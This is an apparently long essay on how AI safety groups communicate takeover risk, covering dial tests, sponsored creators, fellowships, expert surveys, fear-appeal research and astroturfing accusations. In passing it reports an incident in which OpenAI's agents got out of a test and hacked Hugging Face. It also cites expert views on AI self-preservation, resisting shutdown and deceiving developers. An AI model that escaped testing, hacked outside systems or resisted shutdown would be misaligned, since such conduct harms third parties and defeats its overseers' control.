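The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying, so small early increases become enormous later. Psychologists have good evidence for this bias, even in highly educated people who know about it. The bias could well make *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, since the scenario relies on AI systems speeding up AI research. But it mainly affects how soon people expect trouble. The basic takeover argument is about goals and power, and would still hold if progress were slow.

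Finally, people remember information better when they can link it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding about memory to what people engage with and accept, which is plausible but a bigger claim. They use it to explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After* could move people on nuclear war. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

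This is the most convincing of the three, but people may need a precedent more than a personal link. In the survey Travis M. describes, 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effect on society, but only 35% about its effect on their own lives, and just 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. People can evidently worry about things they don't expect to happen to them, though that may not be enough to get them to act.

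### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, people listen to a script or watch a video while turning a dial or moving an on-screen slider to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. Researchers plot the average reading against the script to see at which sentence the audience's reaction worsened. A moderator then asks people why they reacted as they did.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of this, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The best script went through four stages:

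1. Problems people have now: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the July incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Six government measures, including federal testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis.

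The second stage was new in August. The July script had asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which it reports had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

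Engagious expected that talking about everyday harms would give a speaker enough credibility to bring up catastrophe. In July that wasn't enough, and people needed a real example of an AI system doing something dangerous. This fits the idea that they lacked a precedent. The October 2025 message test may therefore be out of date, because the Hugging Face example wasn't available then.

The incident made participants think of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make takeover seem like a story about supervillains. The August script included an admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood, which Engagious thinks gave people a familiar reference point. Among other messages, "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, while "AI is dehumanizing"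 did much better. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation".

All of these findings come from a small number of people. Engagious doesn't say how many took part, but focus groups usually have about six to twelve members. If each round had one group for each of the four audiences, it involved about 24 to 48 people. Engagious doesn't publish the dial scores either, so readers can't check its use of "sizable". It also doesn't say who paid for the tests, but the document is plainly advice for a campaign that wants AI regulation, and such a client would have welcomed these results.

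The comparison between rounds is also hard to interpret because the August script changed in several ways at once. No group heard a version that started with Hugging Face and skipped jobs and data centres. The tests give some support to using a real incident, but they can't show that everyday harms have to come first.

### Getting from an everyday harm to takeover

The founder of an AI safety course, who visited the 2026 creators' camp in Berkeley, has suggested four ways to connect familiar harms to takeover risk, though he says he doesn't know which ones work.

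The simplest approach is to open a single video with a familiar harm, such as job loss, and reach existential risk a few minutes later. The viewer hears the whole argument from one person. But many viewers leave early, as they did with the *AI 2027* film, so the turn towards takeover can't come late. In a one-minute clip, 20 seconds on jobs would take up a third of a script that already has to skip steps in the argument.

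A creator can instead make a series, with some videos on everyday harms and others on takeover. The videos on everyday harms will probably get more views, but the founder warns creators not to conclude that those videos are doing a better job, because their purpose is to bring people to the takeover videos. However, the recommendation feed may never show a takeover video to someone who watched one on everyday harms. If a viewer is interested in job advice, the feed may well recommend more job advice.

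Separate channels widen that gap. One creator would cover jobs or deepfakes and another would cover existential risk, which could let each keep a clear identity. This split only helps if viewers move from one channel to the other, so the first creator should at least mention takeover as something sensible people worry about.

The most ambitious idea is a video about job loss that invites viewers to leave the platform for a free 30-minute course on how not to lose their job to AI. The course would teach them how automation works, how AI systems can help build better ones, and why companies race each other, so that they could judge which jobs will go first. It would then explain how the same trends could lead to a loss of human control, and offer a full course of about 25 hours. A similar version for deepfakes would start with a two-minute quiz on spotting them.

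The course is the only one of the four that allows enough time for the whole takeover argument, and its makers can count how many people reach each stage. Most viewers will drop out at the first click. The job advice also has to be good, which is hard to achieve in half an hour when economists disagree about which jobs are at risk.

### Whether one worry leads to another

A person can be very worried about losing a job to AI without believing any of the takeover argument. An office worker's job is in danger because the AI does what the employer wants, while takeover requires an AI that stops doing what people want. The solutions also differ. Retraining or income support would help the office worker but do nothing about a system that resists shutdown. A video that moves from "AI will take your job" to "AI will take over" therefore gives viewers little reason to believe the second claim.

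Some harms connect to takeover risk better than others. A story about a chatbot encouraging a child to hurt themselves can introduce the point that training produces behaviour nobody asked for, since the developer presumably didn't intend it. Scams and deepfakes show how software with no body can get people to send money or believe a lie. Privacy leads more naturally to governments spying on people, which is a serious danger but leaves humans in charge. Worries about jobs can still be useful if the video is about companies handing over decisions to AI along with the work.

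These worries seem to go together. In the survey that Travis M. describes, people who were more concerned about any one of the 16 items tended to be more concerned about every other one. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A single underlying factor, something like general concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

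So people who worry about jobs are a reasonable audience for a video about takeover, but making them more worried about jobs might not change their views on takeover. The two worries may go together because some people distrust AI in general and others give high ratings on any survey about risk. Half of the participants read longer descriptions of each concern, and overall they were only 0.14 points more worried (on a scale from 0 to 4) than those who read one sentence, a difference that could easily be chance.

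The July dial tests address the question more directly, and their results are discouraging. People accepted the everyday harms and supported the six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, but they still didn't find the catastrophe plausible. That is good news for a campaign that only wants those policies. If a campaign also wants people to understand takeover, the results suggest that its script has to argue separately, with its own evidence, that takeover is plausible, even if the opening goes well.

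### The cost of a hidden destination

Someone who signs up for help with their career and learns half an hour later that humanity may die out could reasonably feel tricked. The deepfake quiz carries a similar risk because organisers use it partly to collect email addresses so they can draw people further in. Neither Seismic nor Engagious measured how people react when they discover a plan like this. Engagious' participants heard the whole script in one sitting, so they had no time to feel that anyone had hidden the ending.

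Many people are already suspicious. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. An AI safety group that criticises these companies for hiding things would look foolish if a journalist found that its job advice was mainly a way to recruit people. The discovery would also give viewers who suspect that talk of extinction is a marketing trick another reason to think so.

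Creators can avoid most of this. They can say at the start, "I'm going to talk about your job, and then about something that worries me more." Some viewers will leave, though probably fewer than if the video opened with "We might all die." The job advice should also be useful to viewers who stop there and never think about takeover again. Creators who don't much care about jobs should probably pick another opening, because people tend to notice when someone is only being polite about their problems.

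## Working through creators who already have an audience

Some communicators think the speaker matters more than the wording. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI on communication, once told people at a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys." CJ says that rant helped bring about Plz Don't Kill Us, the July 2026 creators' camp in Berkeley. CJ told Transformer that the people who warn that AI might kill everybody also love AI and use it more than anyone else. If listeners see AI safety groups as just another part of Silicon Valley, better wording won't help much, but a different speaker might.

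Creators also have viewers whom these groups don't reach. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women, and that her viewers include people in East Africa and the African diaspora and might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. An AI safety group that opened its own account would have to find those viewers through the recommendation feed, and it might well bore them, because holding attention on camera takes practice that most researchers have never needed.

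The most striking example of that skill is a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator at the Berkeley camp, debunking misinformation about how much water AI data centres use. It got more than 800,000 likes. Andy Masley's novella-length Substack essay arguing that people are wrong about the same subject got 452. The gap overstates how much the messenger mattered, because TikTok is a far bigger platform and a short video is much easier to finish than a long essay. Still, Masley could hardly have reached those viewers by rewriting his essay.

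### Research on trust and one-sided bonds

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the effect of the messenger by giving students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article asked whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students thought it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Right after reading, students moved further towards an article's position if they trusted the named source. Four weeks later that difference had gone, apparently because they remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source.

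Creators may also benefit from their viewers' feeling of friendship toward them. In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television audiences come to feel they know a performer who has never heard of them. Researchers now call this a parasocial relationship. It seems even more likely to form with someone who films themselves talking in their kitchen every day.

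The most relevant modern evidence comes from politics. For *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators in the months around the 2024 election, and paid some of them to keep up with the videos. Creators who posted mostly about other things had a larger effect per political video than creators who posted mostly about politics, and participants trusted them more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a science or fashion channel to mention AI takeover occasionally, but the participants watched for months and already knew many of the issues.

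These findings apply only partly to short clips. A parasocial bond takes time to form, and most people who see a clip in a recommendation feed don't follow the person in it, so a fashion creator talking about rogue AI is a stranger to them. Trust should therefore matter most on YouTube channels and podcasts with regular audiences, while a short clip's success probably depends more on the creator's skill.

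Viewers may also trust someone's honesty without trusting their knowledge. Oppenheimer knew about atomic engines, but a fashion creator's followers may believe that she is sincerely worried about AI and still doubt that she understands it. It might help to include a researcher in her video. Oppenheimer's advantage was also lost after four weeks, which is another reason for caution, particularly about sponsorships that pay for a single video.

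Company insiders have the expertise that most creators lack. AI became much more important to voters around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who said the issue had gained as much importance in a week as in the whole previous year. It ranked 22nd of 39 issues, up from 29th in January. Other things were happening too, including the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so the whole rise can't be attributed to Coxon's resignation. But he gave up his job to say what he believed, which is evidence of sincerity that a sponsored creator can't offer.

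Nobody seems to have tested the main claim directly. Seismic compared 18 differently worded messages but did not vary the speaker. To test the claim, an organisation could ask a creator and an AI safety researcher to read the same takeover script, then show each version to some of the creator's regular viewers.

### How much the funder decides

AI safety groups have tried several ways of working with creators, which differ mainly in how much the creator gets to decide.

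| Arrangement | What the funder decides | What it leaves to the creator |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored video (ControlAI) | The subject, and sometimes much of the script | The presentation, and often the wording |
| Grant (FLI) | Which projects to support | Nearly everything after the proposal |
| Frame Fellowship | That 60% of output concerns AI's effects on society | The other 40%, and the angle |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | One video a day, with a few basic rules | The subject, including whether to mention AI |

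### Sponsorship

ControlAI's view counts appear to be strong evidence for sponsoring established creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

Comparing the sponsored videos with ControlAI's own channel isn't fair, because SciShow brings a large audience to whatever it publishes. Many of the people who watched its AI episode would have watched one about volcanoes. Comparing the AI episode with SciShow's usual episodes would show whether the subject attracted viewers or put them off. ControlAI's channel is also a weak baseline. 80,000 Hours took video more seriously, with an experienced producer and presenter for AI in Context. A fairer test would give ControlAI's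 channel the same budget as the sponsored videos, including money for advertising.

The two high view counts may also be unusually good results. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counts 14 videos made with creators between December 2024 and January 2026, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025) reports that 65,759 sponsored YouTube videos drew 19.1 billion views in the first half of 2025, or about 290,000 each. That average is a rough guide to what a sponsor can normally expect, though a few enormous channels probably pull it up. It is less than a fifth of the views for either of those two ControlAI videos. Sponsorship could still be a good deal for ControlAI, which would need years to build an audience like SciShow's, if it ever could.

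A sponsor can be closely involved in the script. A writer from the animation channel Rational Animations worked with Miotti to adapt *The Compendium* into a video about AI that keeps getting smarter, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds, according to *RA x ControlAI video*. This probably kept the argument close to what ControlAI wanted. But Rational Animations was already making videos about AI risk, so ControlAI was most closely involved with a partner that needed little persuading. The video ended by asking viewers to support or join ControlAI. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wished it had offered general advice instead, partly because tying the video to one organisation made it more likely to betray viewers' trust later.

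Other sponsors leave the wording to the creator but keep the final say. In *Nice 1min 80,000 Hours ad on YouTube video*, the person who arranged the advertisement with the YouTuber Tom Scott says they encourage creators to use their own tone because, in their experience, more viewers then respond. They still approved the script and the finished film. The sponsor of a video about takeover has even more reason to check the wording, because a loose phrase there could do more harm than one in an advertisement for careers advice.

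A creator can also share a warning without believing it. Hank Green, the best-known host of SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously and wants his audience to hear a range of them. Some viewers may find him more credible because he isn't a campaigner, but others may wonder why he made a paid post with a group whose central fear he doubts.

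*Zebras all the way down*, a critical essay on the personal website fromjason.xyz, says that Green leaves out the word "extinction" in his video *We've Lost Control of AI* when he reads out the statement in which AI scientists call for reducing the risk of extinction. Green's doubts might explain the omission. He may have thought the softer version would keep more people listening. If this was the episode that ControlAI sponsored, the group paid for a warning without its most important word. ControlAI would presumably disagree with the omission, since it prides itself on talking about extinction "without mincing words."

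### Grants and fellowships

A funder can support a creator's work for months instead of buying one video. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works this way, with 30 projects so far and plans to spend $100,000 a month. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI wants people who already have a following, especially those who will keep returning to AI safety. Its examples range from a daily TikTok news account to a short series about jobs on an existing educational channel.

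FLI influences creators mainly by choosing which projects to fund. In September 2026 it gave priority to three subjects: the race to replace people with AI, harms and incidents involving advanced systems, and the possible loss of human control. The only condition it states for successful applicants is that they disclose its support, and it doesn't mention approving scripts. That leaves them a lot of freedom, although someone hoping for a second grant can easily see which opinions FLI likes. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that some videos backed by AI safety groups cover less dramatic subjects than takeover, such as how researchers measure AI progress.

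The Frame Fellowship gives creators less freedom. It brought 11 creators to San Francisco for eight weeks from January to March 2026. *The Frame Fellowship*, an advertisement for the programme, promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and mentors such as Robert Miles. In return, 60% of what fellows posted had to be about AI's impact on society. Workplace automation counted, so a fellow could apparently meet the requirement without mentioning takeover.

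In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, one of Frame's founders calls the first round a success and reports that the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. That is about three pieces per person each week and 27,000 views per piece, though a few hits could account for most of the views. The founder also says that many fellows' audiences grew to between two and twelve times their previous size, which is easier when the audience starts small. These are the founder's own figures, in a post that also asks for donations, and they don't separate views of videos about takeover from views of videos about jobs.

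About 60% of the fellows then received grants, contracts or partnerships from organisations such as FLI, ControlAI and Seismic. This suggests that AI safety groups liked their work. It also means that one of those groups may well fund a fellow next, so fellows have a reason to please them even after the 60% rule has ended.

Frame is now moving closer to these organisations. Its second round runs for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, according to *Meet the Fellows*. While planning the round, Frame's founder proposed a track that would place fellows inside AI safety organisations to "amplify" their messages. Such placements would give creators better access to researchers and probably reduce factual mistakes. But a creator who spends ten weeks amplifying an organisation's message starts to resemble its press officer, and viewers may trust them less.

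### Free rein in Berkeley

The organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us gave creators the most freedom. The nearly 60 fellows had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave, but it could be about anything, as long as it wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed." They lived for free at Lighthaven, a converted hotel, and Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* reported that each would also get $2,000.

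The organisers tried to talk fellows out of feeling that they had to cover AI. They wanted them to build real relationships with their own audiences, which might become useful later. To explain why, Tyler Alterman, one of the fellows, imagined Ariana Grande suddenly telling her 363 million Instagram followers about AI safety. He thought many fans would find it jarring and lose interest. The plan was for creators to raise the subject themselves, once they cared about it and knew how to fit it into their work.

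If nobody had dropped out, the camp would have produced roughly 1,800 videos in July. Most fellows never had a viral post. The most watched video in the camp's feed was a joke about a woman who runs to her best friend for a hug, which the friend gives her unless she says she texted her ex-boyfriend. Another of the most popular videos showed a fellow trying to make salt from his tears.

The most successful clip about AI was NessAiver's, on data centres and water, which got more than 6 million views. It wasn't about takeover, though, and argued that a common complaint about AI was wrong. He posted a second video to add nuance, which is a good sign for his accuracy. He was already an accomplished communicator when he arrived, so the camp deserves little credit for his skill.

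Avalon Warren came closest to what the organisers wanted. She has more than 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion. After the camp began, she made a video about the Hugging Face breach. Many of her followers had probably never heard an AI safety researcher speak, and the breach is a much better introduction to AI takeover risk than AI's water use. The example is encouraging, but Transformer doesn't report how many people watched the video or what they thought of it.

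Before the results were clear, an organiser called keltan hoped that the camp would get more views per dollar than advertising. By that measure, the joke about the ex-boyfriend would be its most successful result. After the camp ended, keltan said its main contribution was finding talented people and getting them to work on the problem. Recruiting people is a more sensible aim, but it will take a year or two to see whether they keep making videos about AI. The organisers hadn't completed a full review when Transformer published its account in August, and none seems to have appeared since.

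### Losing control of the narrative

CJ thinks the organisers still control the message too tightly. CJ's advice to the camp was "You need to be losing control of the narrative", but they doubted the organisers were willing to "let go of being right". In CJ's view, the camp lacks a moral argument that ordinary people recognise, such as a left-wing attack on billionaires or a conservative defence of the family. CJ suspects that without one it will reach only people who already agree with its founders. Transformer's reporter similarly argues that most people who are angry about AI resent Silicon Valley for pushing into their lives without asking, so AI safety groups may have to let people who don't yet care about extinction take the lead.

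This is probably right about what gets people's attention, but it could easily change the message. If the villain is a greedy billionaire, the obvious remedy is to give the technology to someone nicer. If the takeover argument is right, that wouldn't help, because nobody knows how to control the system. A popular series about greedy AI companies could therefore leave viewers with the wrong idea of the danger. Creators who only recently met the argument will also make more mistakes than Drew Spartz, who knows the subject well and agrees with AI safety groups, but still put "murder" in the title of a video about a simulation.

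AI safety groups could leave opinions and tone to creators but keep some control over facts. They could offer to check a script within a few hours and correct only what is false, even if they dislike the jokes or disagree with the conclusions. This would work for a sponsored video or a grant. It would be much harder at a camp that produces up to 60 videos a day, where a rule against being "neglectfully misinformed" depends mostly on the fellows being careful.

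Another compromise is to agree on what to ask of viewers and let creators decide how to lead up to it. On 3 October 2026, a campaign called Team Human asked creators to publish their own videos and invite viewers to sign the same statement, calling for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the campaign, says the creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. That total counts a person once for every participating channel they subscribe to, and many subscribers won't have watched. At least one participant, Species, was already making videos about takeover. But the statement is short enough that a zoology channel and a physics channel could each lead up to it in their own way.

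Ronny Fernandez, who ran the camp with the writer and sex researcher Aella, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make a video against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and never saw one. The fellows may have found the argument for taking the risk seriously convincing, or many may have preferred to make videos about something else. Selection may also explain this, since Aella and Fernandez chose nearly all of the fellows, and nearly every fellow the reporter interviewed named Aella as a reason for applying. Fernandez worried that fellows who thought the organisers were cool would have an incentive to agree with them.

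An anonymous survey of the fellows' views before and after the camp would help to separate these explanations. It is odd that the best-known doubter is Green, who was paid for a specific video, rather than someone from a camp where people could say what they liked. Green may have found it easier to express doubt because he already had an audience and a career when ControlAI approached him, and he didn't have to live alongside its staff.

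### When viewers withdraw their trust

A group that relies on a creator's reputation can lose out when that reputation suffers. Green had spent nearly 20 years on YouTube and had more than 12 million followers when, in the summer of 2026, some viewers suspected that a chatbot had written the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in one of his videos. Scientific American reports that AI didn't write the line, but that Green was troubled by how heavily he had relied on it earlier in the process. He apologised and said he would make fewer videos (Rogelberg, 2026). Nothing suggests that viewers turned against the ControlAI episode, but a warning about AI would be awkward coming from someone whose fans are angry that he uses too much of it.

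Viewers also have reasons to be suspicious of the funding behind these posts. When the singer Grimes promoted the Berkeley camp, commenters asked what the catch was, and some called it a cult. Critics also accuse such programmes of faking a grassroots movement. Supporters of the AI industry use the same methods, sometimes less openly. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to a political fundraising group backed by technology investors and executives. Marketing agencies allegedly offered creators thousands of dollars per video and suggested scripts about competition with China. Some posts were labelled as advertising but didn't make clear where the money came from.

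FLI's disclosure rule is therefore the least a funder should ask for. Creators could also tell viewers whether the funder approved the script and whether they themselves believe it. A sentence such as "ControlAI paid for this video, and I'm less worried than they are" would take Green about four seconds to say. It might weaken the warning a little, but his viewers would hear about his doubts from him instead of from a newspaper.

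## The case against taking takeover warnings to a mass audience

Some people think nobody should broadcast takeover warnings to a mass audience, even creators who disclose every payment. They worry that a short warning can't be accurate, that it frightens people who can do nothing about the risk, or that it will make AI policy more partisan and even provoke violence.

### What a short warning leaves out

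A video script can easily leave out expert disagreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts reject claims of imminent danger and think such forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate how complicated the real world is. A viewer who hears only "we might all die" can't tell that most of the speaker's colleagues would object.

The AI in Context film about *AI 2027* has drawn the most detailed criticism of this kind. One critic complains that the film doesn't make clear how much the forecast depends on its authors' guesses. Viewers who don't share those guesses have no particular reason to accept the dates. The same critic says the film implies more expert agreement than exists. Other critics argue that the statistical model behind the forecast produces much the same result whatever data goes into it, because the authors' assumptions largely determine the outcome.

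Matt Reardon objects that the film tells a story and never gives an argument. This matters because viewers who doubt the film have no premises to check for weaknesses and can only believe the story or not. One person who showed the film to acquaintances reports that they dismissed the channel as more AI doom content.

80,000 Hours deliberately chose to tell a story because, according to *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the team thought a video explaining why AI might pose an existential risk would need more trust from viewers who didn't yet know the channel. A commenter replied that specific predictions need more trust than an argument that states its assumptions. The team is probably right that strangers are more likely to watch a story, but the commenter is probably right that an argument with stated assumptions gives them better reason to believe its conclusion.

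The forecast has held up fairly well so far, though progress has been slower than predicted. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecast, puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace and rates most of the other predictions as on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
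| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65% depends on how they average the results. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but they prefer the lower figure because almost half of those predictions concern computing power. They also admit that an error in a graph they originally published made progress on coding tasks look faster than their model predicted. According to a later reply on Second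 Thoughts, apparently by one of the forecasters, revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

The forecasters' record doesn't test the frightening part of the story, because a forecaster can be right about OpenAI's revenue in 2025 and wrong about whether an AI will deceive its developers and kill everyone. The record is a reason to take the forecasters seriously about how fast AI will progress, and for the film's makers to add a note about the later dates.

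### What AI experts believe

Surveys show that AI researchers are more divided than takeover videos or their critics usually suggest. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AI with human-level general abilities. That undermines any script that presents superintelligence by 2027 as the consensus. But the question covered only one route to such systems and didn't address how dangerous they would be, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

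Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, a sensible position that one-minute clips rarely express.

Field found that experts' answers tended to fall into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that companies should build advanced AI soon. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off, and 51% expected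 self-preservation drives to appear. A takeover script has to explain these same steps, so experts have trouble with the same parts of the argument as ordinary viewers.

Many of the experts also didn't know the literature they were judging. Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why a system might resist shutdown, but 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew safety concepts well were less likely to think that people can always turn AI off. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

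That explanation is convenient for AI safety groups, but the survey only weakly supports it. People who find the risk silly have little reason to read about it, so their scepticism may well have come before their unfamiliarity. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their work on takeover risk. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. The experts also read a short passage, either a warning about dangerous technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their views barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, a good explanation should have helped at least a little, although people can't learn much from a few minutes of reading.

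Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest and oldest of these surveys. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the most general question was 5%. These numbers are guesses by people who build AI, few of whom had any training in forecasting.

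Even so, they support the best reply to the accuracy objection. If a typical AI researcher puts the chance of such an outcome at one in twenty, the public doesn't need to wait for a consensus before hearing about it. A communicator can say "many experts think this is unlikely, and many of them still think it's worth worrying about" in about five seconds. That reply defends people who say AI *might* kill everyone, but it doesn't justify a book title that says it will, or a video title that calls something that happened in a simulation "murder".

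### Fear with nothing to do

One viewer liked the *AI 2027* film but came away with a dread that "there's nothing I can do," and thought it would be worse for students who graduate after 2027. Another had been avoiding *AI 2027* to protect their mental health but found the film approachable. Two comments can't show which reaction is more common, but researchers have studied the general problem for decades.

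In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Kim Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) set out the best-known theory of how these messages succeed or fail. In her model, people judge both the threat and their ability to do something about it, which she calls efficacy.

| Part of the judgement | What the viewer asks | How it applies to AI takeover |
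|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would it be? | Easy to convey in a sentence |
| Susceptibility | Could it really happen to me? | Takes most of the takeover argument |
| Response efficacy | Would the suggested action work? | Hard to believe of one email or signature |
| Self-efficacy | Am I able to do it? | Easy, if the action is small |

In Witte's model of fear appeals, people who see little threat ignore the message. People who see a serious threat try to reduce it if they believe they can. If they feel helpless, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. The model therefore predicts that making a takeover video scarier will make it less effective if viewers see nothing they can do to reduce the threat.

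The evidence for frightening messages is stronger than this suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals modestly shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The typical person who saw one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that told people how to protect themselves worked better, but the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

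Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used much stricter criteria in *Threatening Communication*. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour, which left very few. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Both analyses support pairing a frightening message with something useful to do, but they differ on whether fear alone achieves anything. The stricter one is probably the better guide for a campaign meant to prompt action, because it measured behaviour and people often don't do what they intend to.

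Neither analysis covers a risk much like AI takeover. Most fear-appeal experiments deal with health, where people can lower their own risk by quitting smoking or getting a vaccine. A person who writes to a lawmaker about AI can't lower their own risk separately from everyone else's, and will probably never find out whether the letter helped. The experiments also measure whether people do what the message asks, so they could easily miss someone who signs a petition and then lies awake worrying.

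Adding a call to action is the obvious remedy, but the action has to suit the threat. "Humanity may die out, so sign up to our newsletter" invites ridicule. One commenter followed the *AI 2027* film's links to careers and then jobs, and found that three of the first five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the sort of company the film had just warned about. 80,000 Hours says it lists only jobs at these companies that can contribute to safety. That may be a good reason to list them, but a frightened viewer who doesn't know the reason might well conclude that the people giving the warning don't believe it.

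It would help to be honest about what a small action can achieve, because a modest claim is easier to believe than a promise to save the world, even if it is less stirring. One letter won't stop a race between AI companies, but a lawmaker who gets several hundred letters may ask for a briefing.

### Money behind the message

When applications for the Plz Don't Kill Us camp opened, the investor Marc Andreessen called the core of the movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money." David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. Both are accusing AI safety groups of astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people.

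Some facts support the critics' charge. Donors have spent heavily on AI safety for a decade, MIRI helped pay for the camp, and most of the creators who came to Berkeley hadn't covered AI takeover before. When Transformer put the charge to fellows and organisers, most shrugged it off. "That does fit the technical definition," said Camden, a fellow. Another fellow, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed backers and succeed only if people connect with their work.

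Wyn's answer is fine for music but rather weak for politics. Someone who enjoys a song loses nothing if a record company paid to promote it. But a viewer who hears that AI needs a global treaty may reasonably take the number of people saying so as evidence, and that evidence is weaker if one donor is paying many of them.

Sacks's version overstates the influence of AI safety groups. In August 2023, well before the current creator programmes began, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. People also rank extinction well below jobs and misinformation among their worries about AI. If the groups had created the public's concern, extinction, which they care about most, would presumably rank first. They may have added to existing discontent, but they aren't responsible for much of it.

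The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. It finished its own eight-week training programme for content creators a couple of weeks before he attacked the Berkeley camp for running one. Sacks has started a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Other super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, claim that AI safety groups want regulation that would favour Anthropic.

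That last claim has some basis, because early investors in Anthropic include Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most important donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he thinks many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. The charge fits some groups much better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a worldwide ban that would hurt Anthropic. But they also sell books about the danger, and creators earn money from views, so they too have a financial interest in the warnings.

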